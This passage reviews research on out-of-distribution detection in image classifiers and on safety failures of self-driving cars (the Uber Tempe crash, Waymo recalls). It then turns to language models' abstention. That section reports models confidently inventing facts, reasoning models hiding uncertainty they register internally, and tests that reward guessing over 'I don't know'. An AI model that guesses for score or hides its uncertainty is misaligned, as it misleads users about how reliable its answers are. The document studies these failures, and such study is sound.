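Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers have a more basic fault, because their scores do not necessarily show what engineers want to know, which is whether an input came from a different source than the training data. Distance scores measure how unusual the input's features are, and confidence scores measure how sure the classifier is about which known label fits.

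A classifier needs only the features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence.

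Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how much information the features contain. The networks were trained on ImageNet, and the unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of related photographs from other classes. The oracle's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect even with the largest network, which had been pretrained on web-scale data. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might have extracted more from the same features.

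Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they also measured irrelevant features. When the researchers used unfamiliar images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer would have to know what the unfamiliar objects look like to choose well.

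A classifier can have low confidence in any one label even when nothing in the image is new. A photograph of a mug on a plate, for example, has two correct labels, so the classifier may split its confidence between them. Li and colleagues found that confidence-type scores distinguished ImageNet photographs with several correct labels from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers can also assign high confidence to unfamiliar images. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

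The researchers also examined several remedies:

- **Epistemic uncertainty.** With unlimited familiar data, they argue, only one setting of the model's parameters remains plausible, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes even for unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment with three classes, a Bayesian final layer did get worse at detection as the data grew. But this requires familiar data to determine every parameter. In Young's example of the hidden bit, uncertainty about the unobserved region persists however much familiar data arrives.
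- **An extra class for everything else.** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", could detect bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- **Outlier exposure.** This improved detection of most new classes, but it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than ten points when familiar objects merely looked different.

The best reply is that a score can be useful without measuring novelty directly, as long as it correlates with novelty. A classifier with 1,000 classes needs many more features than one that separates cats from trucks, and Li and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) argues that even unfamiliar images that score high for one class produce a distinct pattern in the other classes' logits. It assumes that such an image shares local features with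 one known class but lacks its global ones. A nebuliser with a spout might then get a high logit for "kettle" without the moderately high logits for "teapot" and "jug" that a real kettle gets. The paper proves that, under this assumption, the pattern exists and training can strengthen it to improve detection.

Other detector developers accept part of the criticism. *CORE* (2026) describes unfamiliar images that the network classifies confidently as invisible to scores that use only the logits, because the logits leave out any part of the features that the last layer ignores. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested whether the missing information is still in the network. In 19 settings with documents, text and images, a classifier trained on labelled unfamiliar examples identified unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00 from how the network responded to small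 disturbances. No detector without such examples matched it. The information is therefore often present, but familiar data alone don't reveal where it is.

### Familiar objects in tests of unfamiliar ones

Some reported failures come from faulty tests. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several collections that researchers use as unfamiliar data for ImageNet classifiers. They counted how many showed an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, leaving out unclear cases.

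| Collection | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some test images labelled unfamiliar contain familiar objects, either because a whole category overlaps with a known class, as "hayfield" does with "hay", or because a known object happens to appear, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. If 57% of the supposedly unfamiliar images are familiar, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images will appear to wrongly accept 54% of the unfamiliar ones (its FPR95). These labelling errors also put better classifiers at a disadvantage. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network recognised the oranges in the background with high confidence and was marked down, while a weaker one missed them and was credited for its low confidence. Removing the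 faulty images cut the measured FPR95 by more than half in some cases.

Li and colleagues reported that several scores could hardly distinguish "striped" textures from ImageNet photographs, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the striped images often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. This weakens that example but not the wider argument, because softmax confidence did even worse on the two other collections Li and colleagues used, which are much cleaner.

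The test images meant to be familiar also contain errors. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues reviewed 2,597 images from ImageNet's own validation set that earlier annotators had been unable to assign to any class. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that had been labelled an electric ray. Another 962 contained a known object, and the annotators could not decide on the remaining 980. When the researchers used the 655 images as a test, no combination of classifier and detector had an FPR95 below 51%. These images are a deliberately hard sample, because people had already mistaken each of them for a known class, but the result shows that removing faulty images does not make detection easy.

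Tests of object detection software have similar faults. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, found that up to 13% of the items in test sets of supposedly unfamiliar objects belonged to known classes. They also fine-tuned the software on synthesised unfamiliar objects that resembled known ones, so that it would learn to ignore them. This reduced false detections by 91% for one model on a set of driving images. This method suits software that should report only known objects, but a car also needs to avoid unknown ones.

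A mistake in the training data can make a detector perform worse than chance. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents and found that the "unfamiliar" class, memos, had been part of the training data. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. He then checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections for signs of the same mistake. Only one pair showed any, which he attributes to the similarity of its two collections, so the mistake seems rare in standard tests.

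### The Invisible Gorilla study

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception to the usual assumption among researchers that unfamiliar objects are easier to detect the less they resemble the training data. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

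The main test used a network that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. It was trained on photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then detectors were tested on whether they would flag photographs that contained them. The lesions are reddish, and the detectors were better at flagging red ink than black, green or purple. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

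The study covered 40 detection methods, seven benchmarks and three types of network, using medical images and photographs of industrial parts. The researchers labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the added object. On the skin photographs, feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the object's colour differed from that of the lesions, while confidence-based methods lost 1.5. Better detectors tended to lose slightly more, so a small loss alone does not make a method preferable.

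Photographs with red and black marks might also differ in other ways, so the researchers digitally recoloured the charts and left everything else unchanged. Most methods still did worse when the colour was unlike that of the lesions. In another experiment, they added small squares to chest X-rays and tested a network trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the network, dark squares became easier to detect. This is good evidence that the effect comes from the features the network learns to use.

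Anthony and colleagues think colour varies along directions in which the features of familiar images already vary a lot, so the Mahalanobis distance gives it little weight. They used the charts to identify the five directions most sensitive to colour, removed those directions, and tested the detectors on ink marks. This narrowed the gap for several methods. Randomly varying the colours during training did not help reliably, and strong variation lowered accuracy on the main task by 5.5 points.

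The missed marks reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink. A detector tested only with red ink would have seemed much safer than it was.

### Rare novelties and false alarms

Even a very good detector can be wrong in most of its alarms if novelty is rare. Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 contains something new, and a detector catches 95% of these frames while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. In a million frames:

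| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. At ten frames per second, the system raises a false alarm about every ten seconds, while a novel frame appears about every 17 minutes. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 ordinary frames. The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common novel frames are.

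Requiring alarms in two consecutive frames can help. If a new object stays in view for both frames and errors in different frames are independent, about 47% of alarms will be correct. But a reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next, so the real gain may be much smaller. Some later robot monitors look for signs of failure instead of novelty, so operators don't get alarms about new things the robot can handle.

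Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024), in *HD-OOD3D*, measured how rarity affects detectors' scores, using data from lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. They treated 11 rare classes, including wheelchairs, dogs and school buses, as unknown. These made up 28,271 of about 1.42 million objects, or 2%. ODIN had an AUROC of 85.9%, but its average precision for unknown objects, roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds, was only 9.8%. Their own detector, which they trained on labelled examples of the unknown classes, had almost the same AUROC, 86.8%, and twice the average precision, 20.0%. These scores cover only objects that the underlying lidar software had located, which included just 24% of the unknown ones.

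## Unknown objects and situations on the road, from 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data the car recorded.

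### The Tempe crash

The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. At 44 mph the car was then about 110 metres away, and braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² would have stopped it in less than half that distance. Instead, the software kept changing its label for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
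| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the next lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It labelled unknown objects "other" and gave them no goal. It treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

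Suppose an object is six metres to the left of a car's path and moving towards the path at 1.5 metres per second. From two positions recorded one second apart, a system can predict that the object will reach the path in four seconds. If the system has only one position and assumes the object is standing still, it will predict that the object never reaches the path. In Tempe, the system returned to this state each time it changed the object's label.

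The system never labelled the woman crossing the road a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it labelled her a "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, although she was crossing it.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. It recognised an emergency but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

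When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and needed about 26 to stop. Immediate full braking would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, but would not have prevented the collision. The system could not brake that abruptly because it also limited how fast braking could build up, and reaching full force took 1.4 seconds.

The system therefore had a label for unknown objects but no safe response to them. A more cautious system would slow the car early enough to stop, because an unknown object could start moving towards its path. But the car might then slow down for every bag and bin at the roadside. Action suppression was an attempt to avoid such false alarms, and it delayed the response to a real emergency.

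After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of unavoidable collisions. Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the system would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the faults behind this crash, but weaker evidence that the software would handle other unforeseen situations, since the engineers knew about this one when they made the changes. Uber also told investigators that removing action suppression had caused no increase in false alarms. It was then testing at up to 25 mph, so this result may not hold at 45 mph, the car's speed in Tempe.

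### Operating limits and unknown scenarios

Restricting where and when a car drives can help protect it from situations it cannot handle. The US Department of Transportation introduced the operational design domain in 2016 to describe such limits. Uber's domain in Tempe covered mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow. The software enforced the map boundary, while the operator was responsible for keeping to the limits on conditions such as weather.

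The crash happened inside this domain. A domain describes conditions in general terms and can't list everything that might appear on the road. A car can detect that it has left the domain more easily than it can detect an unfamiliar situation within it, because it can compare its position with a map. No similar boundary separates ordinary pedestrians from those the car's designers did not consider.

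A car also needs a way to end a trip that it cannot safely continue. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A driverless car might reach it by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on its hazard lights. Uber's test car instead sounded an alert and returned control to its operator when the automated system switched itself off. A minimal risk condition helps only if the car recognises that it needs one. Stopping can also create risks, for example on a motorway or when many cars stop at once, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

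In Tempe, the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, where every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian on a crosswalk, for whom the car stops | Heavy snow in which the sensors work badly |
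| **Unknown** | An odd roadside statue that has no effect on the car's driving | A person wheeling a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk, for a design that omits this case |

"Unknown" here means that the developers had not considered the object or situation. People commonly crossed roads away from crosswalks long before 2018, but Uber's design did not account for them.

Developers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the system or excluding them from the operational design domain. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and test driving. They aim to make both groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is hard to show for unknown scenarios because nobody can list them.

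Fixing each problem after it appears can be slow when there are many rare ones. If there were 1,000 different hazards, and a car met each one once in 100 million miles on average, it would meet one of them about every 100,000 miles. In ten million miles of testing, a fleet would meet about 95 of them at least once. If engineers fixed all 95, a car would still meet one of the others about every 110,000 miles. A car therefore also needs ways to deal with hazards its developers have not identified.

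### Detecting obstacles without naming them

An autonomous car has to avoid a mattress on the road even if its software cannot identify the object. Many detectors of unknown obstacles start from segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, person or car to every pixel. They also compute an anomaly score for each pixel, using the same kinds of confidence and distance measures as detectors for whole images. A mattress should then appear as a patch of high scores on the road. Edges can cause false alarms, because the network may classify pixels where a car meets the road with low confidence.

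Developers can also use outlier exposure for road scenes. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains its detector on street scenes with objects cut from everyday photographs, resized and pasted in at random positions. But a pasted object may have the wrong lighting or hang in the air, so the network could learn to recognise signs of pasting instead of unfamiliar objects.

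In SegmentMeIfYouCan, a widely used set of tests, the Anomaly Track contains animals and unusual vehicles, and the Obstacle Track contains small objects on the road, such as boxes and debris. LostAndFound also contains small obstacles, and its NoKnown version leaves out objects from the known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compares existing methods on the Obstacle Track and LostAndFound-NoKnown.

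In these tests, FPR95 usually means the share of ordinary pixels that a detector flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Even a low FPR95 can mean many false alarms. If the visible road fills 500,000 pixels and a box covers 900, a detector with an FPR95 of 1% flags about 855 pixels of the box and 5,000 pixels of ordinary road.

Scoring by pixels also gives large objects more weight. If a trailer covers 90,000 pixels and five boxes cover 900 each, a detector that finds only the trailer misses five of the six obstacles but still finds 95% of the unfamiliar pixels.

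Another approach is to find objects first and worry about their names later. Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, built a detector that draws boxes around objects and runs fast enough for use in a car. They trained it on eight road classes, such as cars and bicycles, and put objects from other photograph collections into an additional "unknown" class. A network trained this way might still recognise only the unknown objects it has practised on, so they also taught it to predict occupancy:

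occupancy = area of the predicted box covered by real objects / total area of the predicted box.

Occupancy is the share of a predicted box that objects fill, whatever they are and however well the box fits them. For example, if a predicted box of 10,000 pixels covers 4,000 pixels of each of two neighbouring objects, its occupancy is 0.8. If each object's correct box is 20,000 pixels, the usual measure of fit, which divides the overlap of two boxes by the area they cover together, is only 0.15 for each object. A detector that relied on fit would probably discard the box, although objects fill most of it. UNCOVER keeps boxes with high occupancy and labels them unknown, even if its other scores for them are low.

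Shadows and road markings can look like objects to a camera, and a false alarm could trigger the emergency brakes. Schmarje and colleagues therefore added a filter based on depth. The distance from the camera changes steadily across a flat road surface but stays nearly constant across the front of an upright object. The filter removes a detection if too little of its bounding box has nearly constant depth. It mainly affects nearby detections because it cannot measure these changes far away. It might also remove a real hazard that lies flat, such as a metal sheet.

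In tests, UNCOVER found up to 25% more unknown objects than YOLO-World, a detector that finds objects from typed names. The depth filter reduced the false-positive rate by an average of 18.4%, and recall rose by 4.1%. The tests included both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks and part of LostAndFound, with the pixel labels converted to boxes. In another dataset, traffic lights and signs were the unknown objects. The additional training photographs came from general collections that include traffic lights, so some of these "unknown" object types may have appeared in training.

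Schmarje and colleagues concentrate on objects that a detector overlooks. They argue that if the detector mistakes an unknown object for another road user, the car may still plan a similar manoeuvre. The Tempe crash is a counterexample, because wrong labels led to wrong predictions of the pedestrian's path. Detecting an object without identifying it is enough if the object is stationary, like a box. If it moves, the car also has to track it and allow for several possible paths.

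Other monitors assess the whole camera image rather than separate objects. When researchers compared nine of these on simulated and real driving images in 2026, detectors based on distances between features were the most accurate and consistent, closely followed by those based on density. Methods that reconstruct the image were less reliable. The unfamiliar images showed artificial bad weather or contained disturbances designed to mislead a network. The ranking therefore applies to changes in appearance, and a different method might be better at finding a new object on a clear day.

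### Waymo's recalls

Several recent recalls involved the robotaxi service run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary whose cars carry passengers without a human driver. When a manufacturer identifies a safety defect, it files a report with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For driving software, a recall usually means the company installs an update or restricts where the cars can go.

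In several of these cases, the cars had detected the hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software, but its cars continued to pass stopped buses. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the update.

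On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes the defect as slowing but not stopping after detecting such water on higher-speed roads.

Waymo responded the same day by shrinking the operational design domain. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. Restricting the domain works even if the car still responds wrongly to water, but it depends on predicting where the water will be. A weather forecast can warn of flooding from heavy rain, but not from a burst water main.

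NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which cars entered freeway construction zones. In six of them, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In the other seven, all on 18 May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The filing attributes the Bay Area cases to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both.

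A car that does not recognise a closure needs better perception, while one that recognises it but ranks another hazard higher needs better planning. A detector of unfamiliar objects might not have helped with either fault, because cones and closure signs are ordinary road equipment. The difficulty is working out what they mean together, such as which lane a row of cones closes. The Phoenix closures were also a records problem, because the cars could have avoided planned construction zones by checking an up-to-date list.

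Waymo stopped freeway driving and began updating the software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down if they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its checks for planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June.

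Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another briefly drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 as it tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across the lanes with their lights on so that nobody overtakes. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind because the officer's intention was clear enough.

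California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. The ban covers passenger service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets. Its cars can still drive on ordinary streets, and it continues to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

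On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. The one for closed freeway lanes covers 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none caused a collision or injury. The 11 incidents show that the June update did not solve the problem. It may have made such errors less frequent, but checking this would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

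The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. As in Tempe, the system had to retain what it had already observed to respond safely, although the software faults may be different. Waymo finished the update on 6 November.

Waymo still had no permanent fix for closed freeway lanes on 30 November. California will lift its ban once Waymo has shown that it has corrected the problems. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has set no timetable.

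### Crash rates and rare situations

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. If the human crash rate used for comparison were twice as high as it should be, the 82% reduction would shrink to 64%. The rate would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate the advantage. The figures come from the company, and the details of the comparison matter, but they are substantial evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on the trips they make.

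Such an average can stay low even if the cars are very dangerous in a rare situation. Suppose that over 100 million miles, human drivers would have 100 injury crashes and the robotaxis have 18. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 is near closed lanes, and that a new fault makes the robotaxis 100 times as likely as a human to crash there. If the human crash rate is the same there as elsewhere, the fault causes one more crash on average. The robotaxis then have 19 crashes, and their advantage over human drivers falls from 82% to 81%.

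A city needs the average injury rate to decide whether robotaxis would reduce injuries overall, but a construction worker behind a row of cones needs to know how often cars drive through the cones and what happens when they do. The worker is also exposed to this risk without benefiting from the safer trips elsewhere.

The lack of collisions in the 11 autumn incidents is only weak evidence that such entries are harmless. Even if each incident had a 20% chance of a collision, 11 independent incidents would have about a 9% chance of producing none. The incidents were also not fully independent, since several cars sometimes entered the same closure. Cars that share software can repeat the same mistake within hours, as seven did on 18 May, whereas one human driver's misunderstanding does not spread to the rest of the traffic.

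## Language models and agents that report what they do not know, from 2022

A driverless car can respond to an unfamiliar situation by slowing down or contacting remote assistance. A language model, a program that learns from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next, can write that it doesn't know. Often it instead produces a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal signal of which questions it can answer.

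### Predicting their own correctness

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether models with up to 52 billion parameters could recognise their own wrong answers. In one test, a model answered a question, then read its answer and judged whether it was true. The probability it gave to "True" distinguished right from wrong answers in trivia, arithmetic and programming, and was well calibrated if the prompt included a few examples of the task. The judgements improved when the model first read several of its other attempts at the same question.

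In another test, before proposing an answer, the model had to predict whether it would be correct. The researchers sampled many answers to each question and trained the model to predict the share that was right. If 12 of 30 answers were right, the target was 40%. A model trained on trivia could partly predict which arithmetic and programming problems it would solve, but its probabilities for those problems were poorly calibrated. Predicted chances of success rose when the prompt contained a document relevant to the question.

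A model could predict its own results well by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions contain some information about the particular model, though the effect was small. They also found that replacing one of the options in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", which a model needs when the right answer is missing, made both accuracy and calibration worse.

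Later researchers tried other signals, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews. Asking the model to state its confidence takes the least computation, but models tend to give high, round numbers. Another method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If eight of ten answers to a question about someone's birthday give the same date in different wordings, and the other two differ from it and from each other, the entropy is 0.9 bits. Ten different dates give 3.3 bits. Like the disagreement among several image networks, this measure misses an error that the model makes every time.

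### Familiar names and the default refusal

Part of a model's signal about whether it knows something comes from internal features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. To find the features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

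Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown names, regardless of type. The film "12 Angry Men" activated a known-name feature, while the non-existent "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-name feature. The unknown-name features were also more active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

To find out whether these features affect answers, the researchers altered them while a chat model answered 100 questions about unknown names:

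- **Strengthening the unknown-name feature** raised refusals to almost 100%. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player.
- **Strengthening the known-name feature** reduced refusals slightly. The model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but now made up an answer.
- **Removing the unknown-name feature** from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

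This is good evidence that the features help cause refusals. But strengthening a feature meant adding a signal about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

In 2025 Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* explains that the model declines unfamiliar questions by default, and that features that respond to known names suppress this refusal, sometimes wrongly. When Anthropic activated such features during a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, Claude quite consistently answered that he was a chess player.

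The same thing can happen without any intervention. A review of Anthropic's paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the fact the user wants, and the model then invents one. A model can also recognise a name and still get facts about it wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, which extends the experiments to Arabic, reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

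### Why tests reward guessing

Developers can train a model to decline more often, but this may lower its test scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined were graded this way. On such tests, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

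They propose that each test state a confidence target t in its instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 60% the expected score is −0.6, and the model should abstain. This is Chow's rule in another form, since abstaining loses 1 point compared with a right answer and an error loses 4.

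Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions with certainty, and their best guesses on the other 40 are right a quarter of the time. One abstains on those 40 and the other guesses.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucinations start in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. They expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. The number of facts that appear once gives an estimate of how many the text leaves out, and a model that imitates the text well will still produce dates for people whose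 birthdays are missing.

*Innovation* (2026) points to a weakness in the 2024 framework behind this argument, in which the source of the training text is the only standard of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid and false ones, though it assumes the training text contains no errors.

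The pretraining result also has limited bearing on finished products. OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors worked, states in its summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. That leaves the argument about tests to explain why hallucinations persist. But the proof shows only that guessing maximises the score, not how much test scores have shaped real models. Training copies of one model under different scoring rules would give better evidence. Kalai and colleagues concede that their rule treats all errors as equally bad and ignores other ways to express doubt, such as leaving out a detail. Their April 2026 version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, keeps the main argument.

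### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about the effect of training. The test combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises, some ask about things nobody knows, and others leave out necessary information. For example, nobody can work out the dose for a dog that needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of standard maths and science questions by deleting everything before the final question. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention. Its judgements were correct for 88% of a sample that people had checked, so small differences between models mean little.

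Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long working before it answers, made abstention worse. When Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have, even in maths and science, the subjects they had been trained on. Allowing one of them to write more working, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text), raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.

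The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, then fell after the third, which rewarded answers that a program could check. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues, since that reward gives no credit for expressing doubt. However, the test did not establish that the reward caused the fall.

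The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working but still gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Better detection alone would therefore not fix these failures, because they lie partly in reporting. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more unnecessary refusals.

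### Results from 2026

Newer models can be much better at abstaining, but they vary widely. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, published in July 2026, reports how 57 models responded to 200 invented species names when the prompt allowed them to answer "NA" for an unknown species. Overall, 34% of responses described the invented species anyway. The rate ranged from 0.5% for OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. A model that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score on this test, so a low rate is useful only if the model also recognises real species.

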